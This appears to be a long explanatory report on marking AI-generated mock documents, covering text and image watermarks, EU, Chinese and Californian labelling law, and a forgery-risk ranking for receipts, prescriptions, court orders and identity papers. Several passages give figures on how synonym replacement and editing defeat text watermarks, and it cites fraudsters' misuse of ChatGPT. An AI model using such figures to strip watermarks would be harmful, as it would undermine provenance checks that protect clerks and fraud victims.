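In a 60-token receipt, the restaurant's name and the dish descriptions could vary, and together they use 15 tokens. The other 45 are prices, dates and standard words such as "subtotal", which the model can hardly change.

If the watermark makes 90 per cent of the free tokens green, they contribute 13.5 green tokens on average. About half of the fixed tokens will be green by chance, which adds 22.5. The total is 36, compared with 30 expected without a watermark, and the standard deviation is √15, or 3.87. The score is 6 ÷ 3.87, or about 1.5. Roughly one unmarked receipt in 16 would score as high, so that score is far too weak to count as detection.

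The receipt's fixed wording matters as much as its length. If all 60 tokens were free to vary and 90 per cent were green, the score would be 6.2. With only a quarter of them free, the receipt would need to be about 400 tokens long for its average score to reach 4. A lunch receipt is too short for that, though a long hotel bill might be long enough.

Lowering the threshold helps only a little. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent on unmarked texts, a detector would flag any text scoring above about 2.3 and catch roughly one in five of these receipts.

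Receipts also contain repeated sequences, which can skew the test. If "x" is green after "1", eight lines beginning "1 x" will add eight green tokens, even on a receipt that a person typed. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once. If 20 of the 45 fixed tokens were repeats, leaving them out would raise the average score to 1.9, still less than half the threshold.

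Statistical watermarks are also hard to detect in certificates, invoices and court forms, because most of the wording is standard. Even if only 15 tokens can be freely chosen, that is plenty for a built-in marker such as "The Imaginary Spoon, Exampleton", which a clerk can read without a key.

### SynthID-Text and its tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses between words through a small tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with three rounds. Suppose a model has written "The waiter put down a" and must choose the next word.

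1. The software draws eight candidates according to the model's own probabilities. It might draw "bowl" five times, "plate" twice and "cup" once.
2. A secret key and the four preceding tokens determine three scores for each word, one per round. Each score is 0 or 1.
3. The software pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the word with the higher first-round score goes through, and the software breaks ties at random.
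4. The four remaining candidates compete on their second-round scores and the last two on their third-round scores. The winner becomes the next word.

A detector with the key averages the scores of all the words in a text. Ordinary text should average about 0.5, because each score is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Watermarked text averages higher. In a first-round match between two different words, the winner has a score of 1 unless both words have 0, so the winning score is 1 in three-quarters of these matches. If all eight candidates are the same, as they probably would be for the "00" on a receipt, the tournament has only one possible winner and leaves no pattern.

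Each additional round adds evidence, but less than the one before. The researchers generally used 30 rounds. Averaged over many random scores, a word's chance of winning a tournament between pairs equals the probability the model originally gave it, so the tournament does not push the model towards odd vocabulary.

Google tested whether its watermark affected quality by sending some Gemini users' questions to a watermarked model and a similar number to an unmarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01 per cent and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02 per cent, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, people compared watermarked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference. The watermark slowed a small model by 0.57 per cent. It was easier to detect than green-list watermarking for the same effect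 on quality. All of the researchers worked for Google, but they published the data from the smaller test.

Google then put SynthID-Text into its Gemini chatbot. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes Claude's watermark as a version of the same method. Another Anthropic page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists models from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2 as supporting the watermark worldwide. In six of the older models, unusual settings can make it unreliable.

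In October 2026, OpenAI announced its own watermarking method, textGrain, for ChatGPT users in the European Union. Software developers anywhere can switch it on for selected models, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is adding invisible watermarks to ChatGPT and Codex*.

### How well text watermarks hold up

The most detailed recent figures are OpenAI's own for textGrain, which Desmarais reports in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*. The detector's false-alarm rate was 1 per cent. The length tests used answers to psychology questions, and the editing tests were a separate evaluation.

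| Text | Watermarks detected |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens, about 150 words | About 80% |
| 400 tokens, about 300 words | About 95% |
| 400 tokens, editing test, before any changes | 92% |
| The same, with 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
| The same, with up to 25% of words replaced | 17% |

Detection was also much lower for mathematics and cooking recipes, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch*. Recipes are fairly similar to receipts, since both list items and amounts with little freedom in the wording.

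Xiang Li, who helped write the technical report on textGrain, told Desmarais that weak detection in short passages was a "basic limitation" of text watermarks. TextGrain lets a developer decide how much of a text's entropy, the unpredictability of the next word, to use for the watermark, but a receipt has little entropy.

Edits do so much damage because each word's score depends on the words before it. In SynthID-Text, one changed token can disturb its own scores and those of the next four tokens. Changing 10 per cent of the tokens at random would leave only about 59 per cent of the positions undisturbed. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that SynthID-Text still performs well after cropping, a few changed words or mild paraphrasing.

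Kirchenbauer and colleagues' early calculations were more encouraging than OpenAI's results. They calculated that a 1,000-token text made up only of green tokens would still score about 6.3 after someone changed 200 tokens in the most damaging way. Few real texts are so heavily watermarked, and most mock letters are much shorter. Newer models may also be harder to watermark. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next tokens, which leaves fewer choices for a watermark to influence.

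Most readers can't check a text watermark. Anthropic offers its detector only to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some companies that need to check their own Claude output. OpenAI limits its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. Each company also uses its own key, so a clerk with access to Anthropic's detector couldn't use it to find a watermark in a letter from ChatGPT.

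### Images, print-outs and retyping

Image generators can add a statistical watermark by changing pixels too slightly for people to see. They can also attach C2PA metadata, and software can use its signature to confirm which company issued it.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* that it was adding Google's SynthID watermark to its images as well as metadata. It acknowledged that uploads, resizing, file format changes and screenshots can remove metadata. It described the watermark as more durable, including through screenshots, but gave no results for images that had been printed and then photographed.

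The table compares these marks with an invented restaurant name.

| Mark | After a screenshot | On a print-out | After someone retypes the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance metadata | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Pixel watermark | Can survive | Uncertain | Lost |
| Text watermark | Survives in the wording | Survives in the wording | Survives if the wording is the same |
| "The Imaginary Spoon" | Survives | Survives | Survives unless the typist changes it |

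A text watermark can survive on paper because it consists entirely of word choices. To check for it, someone has to type or scan the words back into a computer. The watermark is present only if a watermarked text model chose the words, so an AI-made picture of a receipt might have a mark in its pixels but none in its wording.

Image watermarks are easier for the public to check than text watermarks. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a free detector that anyone can use for images, video and audio from Google and partners such as OpenAI and NVIDIA. Google DeepMind (2026) claimed in May that SynthID had marked more than 100 billion pieces of content. An expenses clerk can upload a suspicious receipt to the detector and may learn that one of these companies' tools made it, which is an improvement on 2025. If the detector finds nothing, the receipt could still come from another company's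 model or have lost its watermark.

### Origin against fictionality

Even with a perfect watermark, the clerk would learn only whether AI wrote a letter, not whether the letter is real. The table shows this with bank letters, where "real" means that the bank sent the letter and means what it says.

| | A person wrote it | An AI system wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| **Real** | A bank manager types a letter to a customer. No watermark. | The manager has Claude draft the letter, then sends it. Watermark. |
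| **Invented** | A forger types a letter in the bank's name. No watermark. | A teacher has Claude write a letter from the Exampleton Savings Bank. Watermark. |

A watermark detector can tell whether AI wrote a letter, but a customer deciding whether to act on the letter needs to know whether it is genuine. If the customer treats the watermark as a warning, a genuine letter that the manager wrote with AI looks suspicious, and a forgery typed by a person looks safe.

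Genuine documents can also carry an AI watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who used Claude to clean up, translate or format their own press releases could end up with one. Anthropic's later explanation suggests this is less likely with light proofreading, where Claude chooses only a few of the words, than with translation, where it chooses all of them. A family's genuine birth certificate, translated by Claude for a school abroad, could therefore have a watermark if the translation is long enough. Anthropic also says its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

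A made-up example shows how little a watermark might help. Suppose an office receives 1,000 letters, of which 990 are genuine. AI systems drafted 300 of the genuine letters, and people typed the other 690. The remaining ten are five AI-made mock letters that someone is misusing and five typed forgeries. Suppose also that a detector finds 80 per cent of watermarks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of letters without one.

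The detector would flag about 251 letters: 240 genuine ones drafted with AI, seven typed ones and four of the mock letters. Only 1.6 per cent of the flagged letters would be false, compared with 1 per cent of all the letters. The typed forgeries would almost certainly go undetected. If the five mock letters were from the Exampleton Savings Bank, a clerk or a simple search could pick them out without flagging any genuine letters.

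An invented name would not expose the typed forgeries either, because a forger has no reason to use one. The absence of a watermark or a built-in marker therefore does not show that a letter is genuine. But a letter from Exampleton is almost certainly invented, while a letter with a watermark may well be real.

The companies don't claim otherwise. OpenAI has said that its watermark does not verify accuracy, identify the user or establish who owns a text, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU*. In a study of ways to mark AI text, the European Commission (2026) used five criteria:

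- how well a technique separates AI text from human text
- how well the mark withstands editing
- how consistently the technique works, and how hard the mark is to forge
- how easily people can check the mark and understand the result
- whether one detector could work for every company's mark

A technique could do well on all five and still be no help in finding out whether anyone ate the meal on a receipt.

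AI origin is a better clue to fiction in photographs. MIT Technology Review's *Why watermarking AI-generated content won't guarantee trust online* (2023) describes a viral picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved financial markets. News photographs are supposed to come from cameras, so proof that AI generated this one would have been a good reason to disbelieve it. The article suggests that a watermark might have helped platforms act sooner, but asks whether disclosing AI origin would help people tell fact from fiction.

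A photograph of a till receipt should come from a camera, so a pixel watermark on one is a fair reason for a clerk to ask questions. It doesn't prove the receipt is fake, because people also use AI tools to edit real pictures. Claude attaches a signed record to supported files even when it has only processed them. If an employee asks Claude to convert a photograph of a genuine receipt to another format, the new file may have that record even though the meal and the price are real.

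People can also deliberately put watermarks on human writing. Dathathri and colleagues list "spoofing", or making other text appear to come from the marked model, among the known weaknesses of text watermarks. If readers learned to treat a watermark as a sign of fiction, a dishonest person could spoof one to cast doubt on a genuine document.

### What watermarks do better

A watermark does not make a story less believable, because readers cannot see it. A novelist may need a 600-word blackmail letter with believable names and an ordinary Leeds address, which an obviously fake place name like "Exampleton" would ruin. A letter of that length should also contain enough free word choices for a detector to find the watermark, at least before the novelist revises it.

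Watermarks are also easier to check automatically. A program looking for invented towns needs a list of them or data on which towns exist, while a watermark detector runs the same calculation on every text. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text performed consistently across languages.

Detecting watermarks could help AI developers keep mock articles out of training data. If a company published 10,000 watermarked mock articles about the same invented fact and a detector found 95 per cent of them, only 500 would remain, fewer than it usually took to produce a false belief in experiments by Slocum and colleagues. The developer would need the right key, and would also lose genuine articles written with AI. Kirchenbauer and colleagues thought developers would want to exclude those too, because synthetic text is often worse training material.

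A statistical watermark also doesn't require the AI system to recognise a request as fiction. Claude's watermark applies to all text that a supported model generates, so a user can't avoid it by claiming that a mock invoice is real. A built-in marker depends on the system recognising that the user wants an invented document and choosing a suitable name.

Watermarks can help investigators trace a document, but only to the company whose model helped write it. If the same false reference letter reached forty employers, a match with Anthropic's key would suggest that Claude helped write it. Anthropic says the mark contains no information about the user, the organisation or the chat, so investigators would need other evidence to find the sender. Tracing also depends on companies using watermarks, and Dathathri and colleagues point out that watermarking is hard to enforce on models that people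 download and run themselves.

### Using both

The two kinds of mark work well together because they help different people. Anyone who reads a classroom letter from the Exampleton Savings Bank can tell from the invented name that it is fictional. If a fraudster replaces that name with a real bank's, most of the wording will stay the same, so an investigator may still be able to detect the watermark and learn that the letter probably came from an AI system. If the letter is dated 1987, that would suggest forgery.

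When a novelist insists on believable names, an AI system could combine the watermark in the prose with a forensic marker that anyone could look up, such as a telephone number reserved for drama. On a receipt, where the watermark is too weak, readers have to rely almost entirely on the invented name and number to recognize the document as fiction.

A company could also make the watermark a sign of fiction by using a separate key for text that users request as a sample, prop or exercise. A match with that key would suggest that the document was invented as well as machine-made. Anthropic's key gives only the likelihood that Claude was involved. Testing every text against two keys would roughly double the false alarm rate, from 1 per cent to 2 per cent in OpenAI's case. A forger could avoid the second key by not saying that the document was fictional.

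Provenance metadata suits this information better because it can hold words instead of a faint pattern. If a teacher asked for a mock receipt, the signed record could include "invented for a classroom exercise" along with the name of the AI tool. An expenses program could read that and reject the file, however short the receipt was. But if a pupil printed the receipt first, the printout wouldn't carry the metadata, and a clerk could judge it only by the restaurant's name.

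## How labelling law treats fictional AI content

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires AI companies to mark what their systems produce and requires some users to add a visible label. The rules are more lenient towards fiction in one respect, but they deal only with whether a machine made the content. A mock document can therefore comply with all of them and still contain no sign that it is invented.

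### The duties in Article 50

The first duty in the European Commission's *Article 50* falls on the provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. Providers must ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Metadata and statistical watermarks can both meet this requirement.

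Providers need not mark the results of standard editing, such as spelling corrections, or of changes that leave the meaning substantially intact. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include translation among these exceptions. The law therefore does not require a mark on a family's translated birth certificate, although an AI company may watermark it anyway. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

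The second duty falls on the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the AI system, unless the use is purely personal and non-professional. A deployer who makes a deep fake must disclose that AI generated or manipulated it. Under Article 3 of the Act, a deep fake has three features:

- It is an image, a sound recording or a video that an AI system generated or manipulated.
- It "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events".
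- It "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

People must be able to notice and understand the disclosure without special tools, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark.

Deployers must also label AI text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

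The Commission reads the word "existing" broadly, to include things that could plausibly exist. An image of a receipt from an invented but believable restaurant can therefore be a deep fake. Images of dragons, or of elephants driving cars, fall outside the definition because they are unrealistic and would not mislead anyone.

A receipt from the Imaginary Spoon of Exampleton is harder to classify. A till could print one, but few adults would take it for a real bill, so the image may lack the third feature. Businesses therefore have a modest legal reason to prefer an obviously invented name to a believable one. They can't rely on such a name to avoid the label, though, because the Commission expects deployers to consider children and other people in the likely audience who are easier to mislead.

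### The "evidently fictional" exception

The disclosure duty is lighter when a deep fake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work or programme". The deployer must still disclose the AI content, but may do so in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". A film with a digital replica of a dead actor, for example, does not need a label across the actor's face. The Commission leaves the appropriate form of disclosure to case-by-case judgment.

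The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly. The audience must be able to tell what kind of work it is from its style, its setting or their own expectations, and ambiguous works do not qualify. If a work both informs and entertains, the ordinary labelling duty applies. The Commission lists a realistic AI video of Holocaust scenes on social media as one example of content outside the exception.

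The exception applies only if the fiction is obvious, but the Act does not require anyone to make it obvious. If a realistic mock document leaves its audience unsure whether it is fiction, the deployer has to label it more prominently as AI-made, but does not have to say that its contents are invented.

Documents made for training do not fit the exception well. The Commission describes fictional works as "cultural works" and does not count anything with a mainly functional purpose as a creative work. A receipt made for a budgeting lesson is functional, even if every item on it is imaginary.

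Such a receipt may also not need the visible label because, according to the Commission, content may not count as a deep fake if the people likely to see it do not expect it to be authentic. A class that knows the meal is invented seems to meet that description. The Commission also does not expect deployers to consider what third parties might do with the content beyond its reasonably foreseeable audience. Deployers therefore probably don't need to consider the expenses clerk who receives the receipt after a pupil has taken it home.

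### The position in December 2026

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI had come into force on 27 July. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the package gave providers until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems on the market before August. Newer systems had to comply from the start. The extension did not apply to the duty to label deep fakes, as AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

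From 2 December 2026, all these duties apply to both old and new systems. Readers will still come across lawful unmarked AI content, because images generated before 2 August don't have to be marked retroactively, and older systems could lawfully produce unmarked images until December. But a deployer who generated text on matters of public interest before August and publishes it later must label it.

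Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two limits.

### What the code of practice adds

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out practical ways for providers and deployers to comply. The Code is voluntary, and around 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July (CADE, *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*). The Commission has assessed it as adequate, but signing it does not prove that a company obeys the law.

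The Code treats text differently according to its format. "Containerised" text is inside a structured file, such as a PDF or a Word document, and normally needs both signed metadata and a watermark. "Free-form" text, such as a chatbot's reply, has nowhere to store metadata, so a watermark is enough. Text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, does not need a watermark.

A short receipt in a chat window can comply with the Code without any mark. If the AI system supplies the same receipt as a PDF, the file needs signed metadata but not a watermark. Signatories may also let only verified experts use their detectors for free-form text.

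For visible labels, the Code offers an EU icon based on the letters "AI". The icon or an equivalent label should normally be part of the content itself, where people will notice it immediately. Works that are evidently fictional are exempt from these placement rules. For these works, signatories commit instead to disclosing deep fakes without spoiling the work, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

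Bontcheva and colleagues state that labels indicate artificial origin, not "the trustworthiness of the content". They encourage providers to add further details to the metadata, including the names of the AI system and its maker and the time of creation, but their list does not include whether the content is fictional.

### A receipt, a newspaper article and a medical certificate

Suppose a company that trains expenses clerks uses AI to generate an image of a receipt from a real restaurant. If the company puts the image on its public website, where visitors could mistake it for a photo of a genuine receipt, the image needs a visible AI label. The image probably does not need one in a closed class where everyone knows the receipt is invented. A receipt lying on a table in a film may not need a label either, because the Commission does not normally treat AI-made background details in films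 as deep fakes.

A private individual who makes the same image for purely personal reasons has no labelling duty, even when posting it on social media. In all these cases, the AI company must still give the image a machine-readable mark, but no one has to include a sign that the meal never happened. Anyone who uses the receipt to cheat an employer can still be prosecuted for fraud, because complying with Article 50 does not make a deception lawful.

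The second document is a mock newspaper article that a novelist wrote with AI. As text in a novel, it needs no visible label, because its purpose is to tell a story. The European Commission gives AI-generated fantasy novels as an example of text outside the labelling duty, and the same reasoning should cover a realistic thriller. If the publisher includes an AI-made picture of the newspaper page that contains a convincing photograph of a real politician, the deep-fake rules apply to the picture, probably in their lighter form. Again, the Act does not require the page to show that the newspaper is imaginary.

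If a website copied the article and presented it as news, readers might not know it came from a novel. A website that only distributes someone else's AI content is not a deployer, so Article 50 would not require it to add a label. The Commission encourages such sites to keep existing marks and help readers recognise AI content. Other laws, such as libel law, could still apply.

A news site that used AI to generate the article would have to label it unless a person had properly reviewed it and someone took editorial responsibility. The Commission treats fact-checking as the minimum for such a review, which is the closest these rules come to testing whether a text is true. But a site that skips the review only has to disclose that AI generated the article, even if the events in it are invented.

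The third document is an 80-word sample medical certificate in plain text, stating that an employee is unfit for work. It cannot be a deep fake under the Act, because that definition covers only images, audio and video. It also needs no visible label, because a sample for a training course is not published to inform the public. At roughly 110 tokens, it is too short to need a watermark under the Code. It may therefore carry no origin mark, and the Act does not require any sign that the patient is invented.

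If the AI system generates the same certificate as a realistic photograph on a clinic's letterhead, the image may count as a deep fake and need a visible label. Yet someone could paste the plain text onto a real letterhead in a minute and get much the same result. The law treats the two versions very differently even though their forgery risk is similar.

### China and California

China's labelling measures, issued by its internet regulator and three other government bodies, took effect on 1 September 2025. They require hidden labels in file metadata, and visible labels for services that could mislead the public. Unlike the EU's rules, they require visible labels on ordinary chatbot text, as a notice or symbol at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in between.

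The Chinese measures have no exception for fiction, but a user can ask for a copy without the visible label. The provider must first explain the user's labelling responsibilities, and must keep a record for at least six months. A novelist could therefore get a mock article without a visible label in the middle of the story, although anyone who posts AI content online must declare it.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, after lawmakers postponed it from January. It covers AI services with more than a million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). These services must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate, and offer users an optional visible one. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that the duties do not apply to text, and that lawmakers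 were already considering changes to the Act.

The Act also excludes services that provide only games, films, television or similar entertainment not made by users. That exclusion depends on the type of service, so it does not apply when someone uses a general image generator to make a film prop.

The table compares the need for a visible AI label on the three documents.

| Document | EU | China | California |
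|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic receipt image on a company's public website | Yes | Yes, by default | Only if the user chooses |
| Newspaper article in a novel, as text | No | Yes, by default | No |
| Short medical certificate in plain text | No | Yes, by default | No |

China's rules would give a clerk the most warning about the certificate, but the clerk would learn only that AI had written it.

### Removing a label

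Article 50 contains no general ban on removing labels. A pupil who crops the letters "AI" off a receipt at home does not break the article, because a private individual is not a deployer. Companies that sign the Code, however, must try to preserve metadata on files that users upload, prohibit intentional removal of metadata in their terms of use, and refrain from offering tools designed to defeat the marks. For open-source systems, they need only mention the prohibition as good practice in the documentation. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that signatories cannot guarantee that later users will comply.

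China's measures go further and forbid any person or organisation to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the required labels. They also forbid supplying tools or services for that purpose.

California focuses on how companies make and handle the marks. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires visible disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible. This resembles the old federal requirement for indelible words on novelty identity cards. From 1 January 2027, *California Assembly Bill 853* will require large online platforms to check for standard provenance data and, where technically feasible, to avoid knowingly stripping it from files.

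None of these provisions protects a built-in marker. If someone changes "Exampleton" to the name of a real town but leaves the AI label in place, the label is still intact under all three laws, even though the receipt is now much more useful for fraud.

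## Which documents need which marker, and who must notice it

AI labelling laws do not grade documents by forgery risk. When choosing a marker for a mock document, it helps to ask what a dishonest holder could do with the document and who would have to accept it.

### Ranking documents by forgery risk

The ranking below is an untested synthesis, not an established standard. Each document gets 0, 1 or 2 points on each of five criteria.

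| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain to the holder | Little or nothing | A small sum or a favour | A large sum, legal status or controlled goods |
| Acceptance | Nobody would act on it | Some readers check with the issuer | Most readers accept it on sight |
| Who suffers | Nobody in particular | An organisation, or people who each lose a little | Someone who may lose savings, health or liberty |
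| Speed of harm | Months, or never | Days | Minutes or hours |
| Use in getting other documents | None | It supports an application or another text | Other documents depend on it |

| Document | Gain | Acceptance | Who suffers | Speed | Other documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving licence, passport or birth certificate | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Court order | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
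| Prescription for a controlled drug | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Demand for money from a lawyer or the police | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Banknote | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Payslip or bank statement | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Receipt | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Sick note | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Official notice or news article | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Research paper | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
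| Private letter or diary | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Menu | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are judgements, and some are close. A driving licence gets only 1 for acceptance because a barman accepts it on sight but a car dealer may check the number. Research papers get a point in the last column because a journal article cited the mock trial of bixonimania. If acceptance counted double, the top five documents would stay at the top, but news articles and research papers would overtake sick notes. The broad bands are therefore more reliable than the order within them.

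Demands for money rank well above other official letters because the sender claims the power to punish or rescue the recipient. Sophia reported in *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) that people used several ChatGPT accounts to pose as law firms and impersonate real attorneys and American law enforcement, targeting fraud victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* covers a user who described operations that included forging documents and impersonating American officials to intimidate critics. The people behind those operations also ran AI models on their own computers, where ChatGPT's refusals would have had no effect.

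American criminal law partly matches this ranking. Section 1028, the federal statute on false identity documents, sets a 15-year maximum sentence mainly for the identity papers at the top of the table. But according to the text on govinfo, the American government's publications site, that maximum also applies to anyone who produces more than five false identity documents of any type. It rises to 20 years if the offence helps drug trafficking and 30 if it helps terrorism. A ranking by type leaves out quantity and purpose, so an AI system should be warier of a request for 50 student cards than of a request for one.

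### Identity papers, banknotes, prescriptions and court orders

Cashiers and bar staff have a few seconds to check a document and usually no equipment. They look at the features they need, such as the value of a banknote or the photograph and birth date on a licence, and can easily miss a marker anywhere else. Mock banknotes and licences therefore need a different format as well as invented details. Prop banknotes can be the wrong size, and a mock licence for training bar staff could fill a whole sheet of paper. Trainees could still work out the holder's age, but nobody could use the sheet as a real licence.

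A pharmacist has more time to check a document, and has a computer and a telephone to check it with. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1018* covers reports that people used GPT-4o's image generator to make prescriptions for controlled substances. Its summary describes demonstrations by users, not a case in which a pharmacist supplied the drugs.

The best place for a marker on a mock prescription is the name of the drug, because a pharmacist cannot dispense something that does not exist. "Exampletol" would suit a classroom exercise. The name must not resemble a real drug's, or the pharmacist might take it for a spelling mistake and supply the real one. Student nurses learning to calculate doses may need a real drug, but the teacher can give them the patient's weight, the drug and the strength of the tablets in two sentences, without a prescription form.

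A mock court order could lead a bank to freeze an account, a school to hand over a child, or a tenant to move out. Some of these readers will ring the court to check, but a frightened tenant may not. For a law class, it is usually enough to name an invented state, such as Franklin, in the heading and in the order itself, as long as the name is on every page. The system can also leave out the seal and put "Exercise 4" where the judge would sign. If a scene in a novel depends on the order, the author can quote one sentence of it, such as "The tenant shall leave the Mill Lane flat by noon on Friday", and describe how the character reacts.

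Leaving out part of a document makes it safer only if the missing part is hard to replace. A blank driving licence is more useful to a forger than a completed one in the name of Jane Specimen, because anyone can fill in the blanks. For a similar reason, Section 1028 sets the same maximum sentence, 15 years, for making a computer template intended for false identity documents as for making a finished false driving licence.

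Often the user needs only a description of the document. If a character opens a drawer and finds a passport with her brother's photograph and a stranger's name, the reader will understand the scene without seeing the passport. A description is also the best answer when someone asks for a close copy of a current identity document and gives no reason why an invented one would not do.

### Receipts, payslips, bank statements and sick notes

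Built-in markers are usually enough for these documents. An invented employer, bank or clinic marks a document as fictional, just as an invented restaurant does on a receipt.

An expenses clerk may spend only seconds on a receipt but often has software that reads every line. The receipt should have a name that the clerk will notice, such as The Imaginary Spoon, and a reserved telephone number that the software can match against a list. Image detectors are less dependable. Fu and colleagues took 25 crops from each AI-made image and compared the highest suspicion score with the score at the centre, where detectors commonly look. The average gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.327 for documents and 0.241 for other pictures. One detector caught 42.7 per cent of the fakes from areas without text and 53.2 per cent from areas with a medium amount. A detector can thus miss a fake by examining the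 wrong part of the page, whereas software can match a reserved telephone number anywhere on the page, as long as it can read the number.

Lenders and landlords may have days to decide and can ring an employer, so a mock bank statement for their training should name an invented bank on every page and an invented employer in the salary entries, such as "Exampleton Zoo, wages". Contradictory account numbers would be a poor substitute, because the former underwriters and loan processors in the experiment by Ren and colleagues missed most of them.

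The format should change when a lesson depends on a real layout. New employees learning to read a payslip need the tax and pension lines used in their country. The system could put a question beside each deduction, such as "How much would Sam take home without this?", and spread the payslip over two pages. It would then look like a worksheet even if someone replaced the made-up employer with a real company.

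Partial documents work well in this group. A class on budgeting can use a plain table of dates, shops and amounts, with no bank name, account holder or balance carried forward. Staff learning to record sick leave need only the sentence "Priya's doctor has signed her off until 14 March". A complete sick note would add a clinic, a doctor and a signature, which the trainees do not need but someone making a false claim would.

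### Official letters, news articles and research papers

Someone reading a mock newspaper story has only the text, and may see only a screenshot of part of it. Few readers will check a telephone number or look up a village before sharing the story. The marker therefore has to be conspicuous and close to the claim.

Built-in markers are enough if the main claim would make no sense without them. The headline "Exampleton council bans bicycles" names an invented town, while "Council bans bicycles" could be about anywhere. An obviously fictional disease name marks a research paper in the same way.

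Changing the format is useful when a document would be convincing mainly because of its letterhead or page design. A novelist who wants a news report can get it as ordinary text within a chapter, without a masthead, columns or a photograph. A teacher who wants students to criticise a clinical trial can get a worksheet with questions between the sections. Both still need invented names, because someone could copy the text out of the chapter or worksheet.

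A short extract is safer than a whole bank statement, but it can be riskier than a whole news article. People often share just a headline and one paragraph, and shortening the article may remove the sentence that shows it is fiction. If a system supplies only an extract, the marker must be in that extract. In many stories, a description avoids the problem, and the scene may need only "The paper had put his face on page one, above the word LIAR."

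Demands for money need more caution than other letters. In a lesson on scams, the sample letter could come from an invented law firm, with each warning sign numbered in the text and followed by an explanation. The telephone number should be one reserved for use in drama. Unless a fraudster had replaced the number, a frightened recipient who rang it would get no answer, and the demand would go no further.

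### Diaries, menus and private letters

Most documents within a story have an audience, but nobody relies on them to decide whether to pay a claim or hand over medicine. An AI system can therefore write a menu, a love letter or ten years of diary entries without any marker, and the author can use believable names.

There are a few exceptions. A private letter in which a real neighbour admits to an affair could do harm outside the story, for example if someone produced it in a divorce case. A famous person's diary can be worth a lot of money. In 1983 the German magazine *Stern* paid about 9 million marks for diaries it believed were Hitler's and published extracts from them. Konrad Kujau had forged them.

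The text of a mock document alone carries much less risk than an image of old paper covered in a real person's handwriting. If a user wants a historical figure's diary for a play, the system can write it as a script. If the audience has to see the book, the prop maker can use ordinary handwriting and leave most of the pages blank. If a letter would name a living private person, the system should invent a name unless the user has a good reason to keep the real one.

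### Conspicuous and forensic markers compared

The choice of marker depends on what the person relying on the document does before acting on it, because a conspicuous marker fails if that person doesn't look at it, and a forensic marker fails if nobody checks for it.

| Relying reader | Time and tools | Conspicuous marker | Forensic marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cashier or barman | Seconds, usually no tools | Wrong size, or a blank back | Little use |
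| Pharmacist | Minutes, a computer and a telephone | An obviously invented drug | A believable drug name that is in no database |
| Expenses clerk | Seconds, with software | A silly restaurant name | A reserved telephone number |
| Lender or landlord | Days, and a telephone | An invented bank or employer | A reserved number for the employer |
| Person who receives a demand | Hours, often under pressure | An invented office, named throughout | A reserved number, which nobody answers |
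| Newspaper reader | The text alone | An invented place beside the claim | Useful only to someone who searches |

The best forensic markers are in details the reader would check anyway. A pharmacist has to look up a drug to dispense it, and a cautious landlord will call an applicant's employer. A wrong day of the week on a receipt is a weaker marker because nobody has to check the day to approve the receipt.

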